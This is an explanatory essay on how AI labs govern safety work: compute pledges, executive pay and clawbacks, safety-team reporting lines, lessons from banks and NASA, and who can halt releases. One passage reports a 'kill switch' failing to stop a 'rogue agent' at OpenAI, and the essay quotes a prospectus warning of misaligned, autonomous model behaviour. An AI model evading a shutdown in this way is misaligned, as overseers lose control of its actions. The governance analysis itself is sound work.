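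However, OpenAI had promised less than many people assumed. The 20% applied only to compute it had secured by July 2023. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI also spread the spending "over the next four years" and said that many teams would contribute. If the secured compute was 100 units, the pledge was for 20 units, or 5 a year if spent evenly. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, safety would get 5% of the company's compute in the first year, 1.7% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Over the four years, a pledge kept in full would come to 0.5% of all the compute OpenAI used.

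These growth figures are invented, but they show that a share of 1–2% would not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Stronger evidence is that its leaders reportedly kept refusing requests from a team they had promised chips. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much compute the team received.

Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had left by August 2024. They had other grievances, so the departures do not show how much access to compute mattered, though good researchers with offers elsewhere will probably not wait long for it.

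Figures for safety spending in 2026 are scarce and hard to compare. Constantin estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of compute at OpenAI. That would be far more than the Superalignment team ever received, but the team did research rather than monitor models at work. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, but these totals do not show how much went to safety.

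Staff moves can be just as hard to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, just under 3% of its September workforce, to security, reliability and privacy. Taking people off products has a commercial cost. But reliability work is partly about keeping the service running for customers, and few of these engineers are likely to be looking for reasons to delay a model. Their incentives also depend on who decides their next promotion, because an engineer who expects to return to her old product team in six months has a good reason not to annoy it.

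### What Anthropic's prospectus says about pay and safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in 318 pages, alongside a warning that the company might not achieve that purpose.

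Anthropic's purpose does not seem to affect how it sets executive pay. Chief executive Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* says executive pay is meant to retain leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company can take back pay after a correction to its published accounts, and it bars executives from hedging their shares. Neither article mentions a safety target.

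Some of the shares are conditional on the company's stock-market listing going ahead. Between June 2025 and July 2026, Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each received about 4.6 million share units with that condition. At the $25.91 a share that investors paid in an April 2026 sale, each stood to gain about $120 million. An alarming safety finding in those months could have delayed both the listing and their shares.

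A listing also gives executives a motive to disclose risks, because investors can sue over risks that a company hid. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the prospectus contains about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning that Anthropic's models may behave in "misaligned, or autonomous ways". But general warnings like this protect the company without revealing what its evaluators found in any particular model.

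The founders have also promised to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. This weakens their personal motive to get rich, but perhaps less than it seems. The 20% each founder keeps is still a fortune, and planning to give shares away gives them an unselfish reason to want the shares to be worth more.

The board could change the formula fairly easily. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Financial Express reports that he also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay. So at least one director will hear about safety problems and help set executives' pay.

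### Ring-fenced compute and money

A simple remedy for a broken budget promise is to put the resources outside executives' control. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes a fund for OpenAI's preparedness team and its safety advisers that does not depend on the company's growth. He takes the idea from agencies such as the US Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest on the government securities it holds, so politicians cannot cut its funding when they dislike its decisions. The safety staff could then oppose the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods.

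Superalignment's experience suggests that a compute guarantee should be set as a share of the compute the lab uses each quarter, because a share of a past total becomes a smaller fraction of the lab's compute as the company grows. The guarantee should also cover current chips and specify who gets priority when a safety experiment and a product run need the same machines. A board member should receive the usage records, which labs keep anyway.

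Executives could still meet the guarantee by relabelling other work as safety. Suppose a lab promises 10% of its compute to safety, and its product filters and monitoring already use 8%. If it counts those, it can keep its promise and leave the evaluators with 2%. Tech Brew reports that Altman told the New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A fixed quota would give any lab a reason to call more of its work safety-adjacent. A separate minimum for internal evaluators would narrow the loophole, since it is easier to agree on who the evaluators are than on what safety means.

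A fixed share of compute can also go to waste when a team has no good use for it, or limit the team when it needs more. Caputo accepts that resources spent on safety can't go to products that could do a lot of good. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for testing, where the need is predictable and a shortage may go unnoticed, but the case is weaker for open-ended research, where nobody knows the right amount.

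### Deferred pay and clawback

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concluded that banks had paid people for profits that later turned into losses. They made banks defer part of each bonus for several years, so that the bank could cancel it if the profits proved false. They also introduced clawback, which means recovering money already paid to the employee. Britain went furthest and made its most senior bankers wait up to eight years, but in 2025 it cut this to four, partly to keep its banks competitive.

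Holding back launch bonuses would be useful to AI labs because a dangerous release may look like a success for a long time. If a reckless release has a 10% chance of causing a visible accident in each year that follows, a lab that holds the bonus back for one year has a 10% chance of finding grounds to cancel it. Over five years, that chance rises to 41%. But a delayed bonus is worth less to employees. Someone who values money 10% less for each year of delay would treat a dollar in five years as worth 59 cents, so the lab would have to promise her about $1.70 to match a dollar today.

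*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models what happens when a regulator requires banks to defer managers' pay. Moderate deferral reliably makes managers more careful about risk only if they have good enough job offers elsewhere. Very long deferral backfires. Leading AI researchers have excellent offers elsewhere, so the model gives some support for moderate deferral at labs, though a lab that adopted it alone might lose people to its rivals.

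In *How do bonus cap and clawback affect risk and effort choice?*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018) paid volunteers to choose between projects under different bonus schemes. Bonus caps and clawbacks led to safer choices, but the effect faded once participants had to hit a performance target to earn any bonus. Deferring pay may likewise have less effect at an AI lab that still demands a launch by a set date.

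Most clawback rules also cover too little to matter for safety. US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover pay only after a correction to the accounts, and only if executives earned it by meeting financial measures. Shares that vest with time are exempt. If Anthropic's policy goes no further than this minimum, it would reach very little of what Amodei earns, and no safety failure would trigger it.

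People also adapt to what a rule covers. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* that managers at firms with clawback provisions did less of the accounting manipulation that leads to restatements but more of another kind, such as cutting research spending to raise that year's profit.

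It is hard to choose what should trigger taking back an executive's pay. If a lab did so after any serious incident, executives would have a reason not to search the logs. That would be especially harmful because labs already take months to notice some incidents. It makes more sense to take back pay for concealment, such as skipping a required test or altering a report. Even then, boards can be slow to act. In 2016 Wells Fargo's directors took back $41 million from the bank's chief executive after staff under pressure to hit sales targets had opened accounts that customers never asked for. The Los Angeles Times had exposed the pressure and some of the fake accounts three years earlier.

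### Safety targets in executive bonuses

Two large companies gave safety or security more weight in their bonuses in 2024 after public failures. In January, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in mid-flight. Boeing then based 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division on safety and quality. Previously, 75% had depended on financial results. US government reviewers blamed weak security at Microsoft for a break-in that let Chinese hackers read officials' email. From July 2024, Microsoft's board based one-third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses on cybersecurity.

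Microsoft's security score affects only part of the cash bonus, which is small next to the rest of the pay. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, received $79.1 million in the year to June 2024, about $71 million of it in stock. His cash bonus was $5.2 million, after he asked the board to cut it by about half because of the security failures. The score is therefore a much weaker incentive than the stock, but it does give the board a reason to discuss security every year.

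Nobody can yet say whether either change worked. US regulators capped Boeing's production and stepped up inspections at the same time, so any improvement could have come from those measures. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations, but there might have been more such attacks without the new bonus.

Broader studies have mixed results. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), in *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation*, found that firms that adopted social and environmental pay criteria went on to cut emissions and focus more on the long term. But the firms chose to adopt the criteria, so they may have been improving anyway. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, found that only 2% of large US companies that disclosed results missed all their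 environmental and social targets, while 22% missed all their financial ones. Either executives are much better at meeting environmental and social targets than financial ones, or boards set easier environmental and social targets.

The main objection to safety bonuses is that people can game them, though the clearest example required no dishonesty. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. The company still awarded its executives safety bonuses for that year and described it as its best ever for safety, because its formula relied heavily on the rate and potential severity of incidents across the whole fleet. An annual rate can track minor injuries because they are common, but a blowout is too rare to show up until it happens, and even then it barely counted in Transocean's formula.

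AI labs would face the same problem, and the multitask model shows why adding a measure of safety to the bonus formula may not solve it. If e1 now stands for checks that the formula counts, such as completed tests, and e2 for checks that it doesn't, such as thinking up an attack that nobody has tried, the algebra is unchanged. With m at 1 and δ at 0.5, doubling the reward for counted checks from 1 to 2 reduces uncounted checks to zero. The lab would record more safety work even though nobody was looking for new dangers.

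Some measures are harder to game than others. A board could ask how quickly the lab noticed its incidents, whether evaluators got the time and compute in the original plan, and whether outsiders who repeated a test got the same result. Even these measures would create pressure if a formula tied them to bonuses. An evaluator who knows that her answer will cut her boss's bonus may decide that she had enough time even if she did not. It is probably better to let directors use their judgement to reduce a bonus afterwards, with written reasons, than to promise an amount for each score. The amount at stake should also be large enough to matter to an executive who holds shares in the lab.

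### Equity that depends less on one launch

A lab could also change the shares themselves, for example by paying staff according to the average share price over several years. If a launch lifts the price by 10% for one year, an evaluator with $5 million in shares who can sell that year gains $500,000. With a four-year average, she gains $125,000 and still has a stake in avoiding accidents. Anthropic's listing terms have a similar but unintended effect. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first trading day and another 35% after the company published its annual results, according to IBTimes UK. But those restrictions last months, and a model's dangers may take longer to appear.

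Paying evaluators entirely in cash would go further. Anthropic already applies this principle to the trust that will elect most of its board. The trustees must have no financial interest in the company, and their chair receives a fixed annual fee, as Financial Express reports. Outside directors, by contrast, will receive $325,000 a year in stock.

Evaluators would be hard to recruit on cash pay alone. A researcher who took cash instead of equity at Anthropic in 2023 would have watched colleagues become multimillionaires, and few people would accept that twice. A lab could offer a higher salary, but matching those gains would be extremely expensive. The people who did accept might be unusually committed, which is good for m, or they might have no better offer.

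Letting evaluators' shares keep vesting after dismissal looks cheaper and more useful. In October 2026 Anthropic gave its three top executives severance agreements. According to Financial Express, an executive's time-based shares would keep vesting for 12 months after dismissal without cause, and Dario and Daniela Amodei would each also receive 24 months' salary if dismissed this way. A lab could give its internal evaluators the same vesting terms. An evaluator who lost her job after an unwelcome report would then still receive the shares due to vest over the next year, and the lab would pay nothing extra unless it dismissed her.

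## Where the safety team reports

A safety evaluator's manager decides what she works on and often who reads her findings first. A lab could put its safety staff inside the research organisation, in a separate division under the chief executive, or under a risk officer who works for the chief executive but also reports to the board.

### Three reporting lines for the same evaluator

Suppose research leadership decides in January to train Heron on a large collection of security code, which will probably make it better at hacking.

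If safety staff sit inside research, an evaluator will probably be in the meeting or hear about it over lunch. She can have new hacking tests ready before the first checkpoint, and she can suggest leaving out the worst of the code while that is still easy. But if research leaders turn her down, she has to appeal to people who have already decided and who are responsible for finishing Heron. The disagreement may end in a private conversation that leaves no record.

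The head of a separate safety division ranks alongside the head of research, so the chief executive hears both sides of the dispute, and nobody in research decides the evaluator's promotion. But the evaluator may not learn about the security code until the checkpoint arrives in May, and researchers tend to be guarded with people whose main job is to find problems in their work. The division also still faces pressure to ship, because the chief executive wants Heron released and can replace the head of safety.

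The idea of a risk officer who reports directly to the board comes from banking. In its strong form, the officer meets directors without other executives present, and the chief executive needs the directors' consent to dismiss the officer. A chief executive who expects the directors to hear about a safety problem anyway has less reason to play it down. But executives may stop confiding in someone who reports to their own bosses, and part-time directors may struggle to judge technical disputes.

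A reporting line to the board doesn't determine where the evaluators work. They could sit beside the launch team every day while someone outside research decides their pay. Access depends mostly on where staff work, and independence mostly on who controls their careers, so a lab doesn't have to trade integration for independence, although people often discuss them as if it did.

In a hypothetical case, a danger in Heron affects the release decision only if evaluators find it in time and their finding reaches the decision-maker intact.

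| Arrangement | Found in time | Reaches the decision-maker intact | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside research | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Separate division | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Working beside research, with a line to the board | 85% | 80% | 68% |

Because the two chances multiply, a lab gains more by improving the weaker one. With safety inside research, raising the chance of reporting by ten points would increase the overall chance by nine points, while raising the chance of finding by ten would increase it by only five. The bottom row also assumes that evaluators lose little access by having a line to the board. If executives shut them out and the chance of finding the danger fell to 55%, the overall chance would be 44%, slightly worse than with no line to the board.

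### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to early 2026

The Superalignment team was part of research, but Sutskever, who led it with Leike, was also chief scientist and a director. On paper, the team had early access to models, a powerful sponsor and representation on the board. Its standing and its access to the board both depended on Sutskever. The team was represented on the board for about four months, until he lost his seat when Altman returned in November. By the following May, both leaders had left and the team no longer existed. Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

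The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Miles Brundage, who led the team, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it and moved its staff to other departments. He cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. If he was right, the executives knew the team's main conclusion and broadly accepted it. But no particular decision seems to have depended on it.

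Fortune reported that some of the team's research continued under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. In these reorganisations, the work often continues after the group that could have combined the results is disbanded.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. It was a small team under Joshua Achiam that helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission. Gizmodo describes it as an apparent successor to Superalignment, but the two were similar mostly in name, since Superalignment had done technical research. When OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, Achiam became "chief futurist". He resigned in July 2026.

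All this time OpenAI also had a Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. In July 2024 the company moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare teams. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now did preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over all governance. This group of senior staff recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, and the group's own leaders rotate through one-year terms.

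Caputo had examined an earlier version of that group in 2024 and found that it offered little independence. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, and nothing protected them from removal. The group could also dismiss a risk that Preparedness had found and recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments and that members get protection from removal, like officials at independent agencies. He accepted that this would slow decisions.

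Protection from removal would not have fixed poor coordination. One former employee wrote to Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. This is a valid reason to bring the teams together, and OpenAI's research leadership cited it in 2026.

### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, and made her vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. These details come from a Wired report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The reorganisation was the second in less than two years to put OpenAI's safety organisation under a research lead, according to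 Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

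Chen rightly points out that delays matter more when training cycles are shorter. If evaluators hear about a change in training three weeks late, they lose about 12% of a six-month cycle but about 35% of a two-month one. A separate division that waits for a finished checkpoint would fall further behind each time the cycle shortened.

Critics reply that his argument addresses access but not independence. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter post, argues that the reporting structure, in which safety teams report to Glaese and she reports to Chen, matters more than the number of departures. Shorter release cycles make this worse, because an evaluator who loses an argument in her own department has less time before launch to find someone outside it who will listen.

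Glaese's earlier job raises a further difficulty, because alignment researchers and evaluators now share a boss. An evaluator who finds that one of the alignment methods failed has to report bad news about work that her own vice president supervised. Glaese may handle this well, but nothing in the reporting structure helps her do so.

The reporting chain is also long. A finding about biological weapons might pass through a subject lead, Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reached Altman. If each of the four dropped a given caveat 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, the caveat would reach Altman about 41% of the time. The Safety Advisory Group gives formal findings a shorter route, so the risk of losing information is greatest for concerns that have not yet become formal findings.

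OpenAI's next steps only partly support the critics' case. In August it paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). So the merged organisation was able to hold a model back even when that meant a major sacrifice. But the pause came after the break-in at Hugging Face had become public, and a safety team needs much less independence to win an argument under public scrutiny.

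There is no direct evidence that OpenAI merged the teams to weaken them. Gizmodo's more generous reading is that the industry is young and where safety work is needed keeps changing. The merger cannot have been a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which began on July 11, the day after Wired reported the merger.

OpenAI did lose experience through the departures. Sandhini Agarwal, who was chairing the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Evaluators rely heavily on people who know whom to ask and what the company has promised, and a new head needs time to learn this, whoever the team reports to.

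Outsiders find it harder to tell whether staff can still disagree. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote an open letter to the board, its safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers took their case to people outside the research line only after they had left, so the letter is weak evidence about whether that route works for staff who could still lose their jobs.

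### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

An OpenAI spokesperson denied to The Next Web, a technology news site, that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement.

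The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's statement describes much the same division of work. Constantin (2026) updated *OpenAI preparedness team* on August 18 to include the denial, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that OpenAI had not previously named the executive responsible for this work. Nobody appears to have lost a job. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself.

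Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as a team. OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, but it still hired someone to lead Preparedness the following winter. To tell whether a team exists now, an outsider would want to know whether the subject leads share a budget, whether they write a single report, and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for all of the work. OpenAI's statement does not include this information.

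Constantin worries that no single team now assesses a model's risks together. Suppose Heron scores just below the threshold for hacking and just below the threshold for self-improvement. Each subject lead correctly reports that it has not reached "High". But a model that is fairly good at both breaking into computers and improving its own tools may be more dangerous than either score suggests. Someone has to be responsible for noticing that. It could be Jain, but she also runs everything else in safety.

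Dividing the work by subject has advantages. A biologist is the right person to judge a biology test, and a lead who sits with the cybersecurity researchers will hear about new attack techniques early. The arrangement mostly needs one person whose main job is to combine the results and who can ask for tests that fall between two subjects.

### Evidence from banks

Banks have had risk officers for decades, and researchers used the financial crisis to compare them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. The score reflected, among other things, whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks with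 higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with higher scores in one year also had lower tail risk the next, measured by how far their shares fell on their worst trading days.

Most of that score measures the officer's status. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, examined the reporting line itself. They studied about 370 US banks but had data on the risk officer for far fewer. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

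These results favour having the risk officer report to the board, but the banks chose their own arrangements, and cautious banks may be more likely to choose a strong risk officer. Suppose that 50 banks are cautious and have a 5% chance of failing in a crisis, while another 50 are bold and have a 20% chance, whether or not their risk officer is strong. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a strong officer, then on average 8% of the banks with strong officers will fail, compared with 17% of the rest. A researcher would find that banks with strong officers failed about half as often, even though the officers prevented no failures.

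Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this objection by also comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences in character between banks. This comparison cannot remove the effect of a board becoming more cautious and appointing a stronger risk officer for that reason.

There are other reasons to doubt that the findings carry over to AI labs. A bank's risk officer works with loans and trades that already have prices and default rates, and banks lose money often enough for the officer to learn from it. Regulators also inspect banks and can question the officer. A lab's evaluators have to invent their measurements, and to do that they need access to a model that someone else controls. Access therefore matters more at a lab than at a bank, so copying a bank's reporting line while moving the evaluators away from research might leave a lab worse off. Aebi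 and colleagues also measured what happened to shareholders, whereas the main concern about AI is harm to everyone else.

### Evidence from NASA

NASA is closer to an AI lab in some ways, because its engineers were working with a new technology under pressure to meet a schedule. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them.

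The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff attended the key meetings but stayed passive, so worried engineers could not raise their concerns through them. NASA had set up a safety office at its headquarters after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. But the shuttle programme still funded the safety staff who worked on the shuttle, and headquarters had no direct authority over them.

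NASA's safety staff had access, and a separate safety office existed on paper, but they lacked money and a boss from outside the programme. The board recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over all shuttle safety staff. It also recommended a separate engineering authority that would control technical requirements and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

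The Columbia accident shows a weakness that an organisation chart can hide. A lab could announce that its evaluators report to the board and still let the head of research decide how much compute they get. Even if NASA's safety office had been more independent, it would have helped only if the engineers who suspected the damage had talked to it. Columbia is only one accident, though, and investigators who know the outcome can always find something in the organisation that seems to explain it.

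### What other labs have put in writing

Anthropic's published policy comes closest to giving a risk officer direct access to the board. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy describes a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether it gets enough resources. The officer proposes changes to the board and must promptly tell it about breaches that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also its chief science officer. A founder is hard to sideline and hears about plans early. But Kaplan also helps to lead the research he is supposed to check, so Anthropic has much the same conflict as OpenAI, at a more senior level.

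Google DeepMind relies on committees. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. They work in security, responsibility and alignment respectively, which suggests that several departments share the work. Under the framework's February 2025 version, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review plans for models that reach a dangerous level of ability. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the lab's chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. A committee makes it harder for one executive to suppress a finding, but it can also leave nobody in particular responsible for following it up.

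Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) leaves the decision to senior leaders after specialists have reviewed the risks, and names no risk officer. In its Risk Management Framework (2025), xAI said it intended to assign a "risk owner" to each major area of risk, such as cyberattack or loss of control. These owners would resemble OpenAI's subject leads, with the same gap between subjects.

None of these documents specifies who promotes evaluators, who can dismiss them, or who sets their budget. An outsider can learn from them which committee reads a report, but not whether the evaluator who wrote it risked being penalized for it.

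### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all.

That chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing how the company manages them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work of managing them, and providing assurance that this work is adequate, which is internal audit's role. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be adequate. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management, and executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates. A different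 executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management, which includes assessing the risks, and must not also be responsible for research or product development.

OpenAI's July merger fits this model poorly, because Glaese, who may be the executive who monitors risk, also has research in her title. OpenAI could still comply, because the Code allows other arrangements and the company might assign the monitoring to someone else, such as a Safety Advisory Group leader with no research role. OpenAI's published governance framework dates from May 2026, before the merger. Anthropic would have to give a similar explanation if Kaplan did the monitoring.

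The Code also asks companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and compute. This addresses the weakness that investigators found at NASA, although the company is the first to judge how much is enough. Its provisions on culture ask leaders to let staff challenge decisions about risk, and to give those who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives.

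A lab could keep most of what Chen wants and still meet the Code's stricter model by treating safety staff as two groups. Alignment researchers and the people who build filters need early influence more than independence, so they should report to research. Internal evaluators need both early influence and independence. They could still sit with the researchers, see training plans and attend the launch team's meetings, while an executive who isn't responsible for releasing models sets their pay and budget and a board committee must approve any dismissal of their leader. At OpenAI, this would mean moving the subject leads out of Glaese's reporting line but keeping them next to the researchers whose models they test.

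## Who can stop a release or a training run

Suppose Heron's evaluators have an independent boss and a secure budget, and they conclude that the launch should be delayed. Whether it is delayed depends on what power they have.

If safety evaluators can only advise, they give their view and the executives decide. If they can delay a launch, they can hold it for a limited time, perhaps two weeks for more tests, after which it goes ahead unless someone else objects. If they have a veto, they can block the launch for as long as they choose. Someone with the power to overrule can reverse another person's decision to launch or to stop. For example, a board can halt a launch that the chief executive approved. A chief executive may also be able to cancel an evaluator's veto, and if that can happen the same afternoon, the evaluator is really an adviser.

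Labs can give many people the power to delay a release or training run, because a short pause is only a small setback. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish that a serious security alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it, even without proof that anything has gone wrong.

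Someone with the authority to stop a run also needs a reliable way to shut it down. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned in 2026, described an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. In November OpenAI disclosed a central "Control Room" that can cut off output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, IT之家 reported. OpenAI built it into the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own switch.

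### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A person with formal authority can lack real authority when someone else knows more.

In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects. At least one project would be a disaster, so neither picks at random. Both can work to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his favourite, and the principal does best to accept it as long as their interests overlap enough. If neither finds out, no project goes ahead.

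In a hypothetical case, the chief executive must choose whether to release Heron to everyone, to vetted customers, or without its hacking tools. The best plan is worth 100 to her. The plan the evaluators like best is also her best plan 80% of the time, and is otherwise worth nothing to her. She investigates closely enough to judge for herself in 10% of cases. The evaluators work harder when their work is more likely to matter, so their chance of finding a good plan is set at 90%, the chance that she won't decide without them.

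She then follows the evaluators' recommendation 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they have most of the real authority even though she has all the formal authority. Her expected gain is 10 + (0.81 × 80), or 74.8.

If she doubles her own digging to 20%, the evaluators expect her to ignore them more often, so their chance of finding a good plan falls to 80%. Her expected gain drops to 71.2, even before accounting for the time she spends. But if their favourite plan suited her only 40% of the time, the same extra digging would raise her gain from 42.4 to 45.6. Close supervision is more useful when interests diverge, but it always reduces the agent's initiative.

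A real lab differs from the model in ways that mostly hurt the evaluators. When nobody knows enough about Heron, the launch still goes ahead because its date is already set. The chief executive also hears from the launch team, who know Heron best and want to ship it, so if she follows whoever is best informed, she may well follow them. Directors can reverse her decision, but most of what they know about Heron comes from her, which leaves her with much of the real authority over the decisions they are supposed to check.

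Real authority can come from staff support as well as from knowledge. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had an undisputed right to remove Altman, but they reinstated him within days because nearly all of the staff demanded it.

### Who decides at three labs

The labs' published documents mostly describe formal authority.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (third framework, 2025) |
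|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Staff who write reports on abilities and safeguards | Not named |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board, advised by or acting through its Safety and Security Committee | Nobody named; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the reports | Nobody named |
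| Who oversees changes to the policy | Safety and Security Committee reviews major changes | Board approves them after consulting the Trust | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" |

OpenAI's advisory group works from one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. But Stelling and colleagues point out that leadership can also decide without the group, and leadership has final responsibility for accepting any remaining risk. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. Read literally, this makes the group's review optional, though it might just be loose drafting.

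OpenAI's board has had the right to reverse release decisions since December 2023, a month after Altman's brief removal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. In September 2024 the company turned the Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that could delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair, and Altman left the committee, according to Obsolete.

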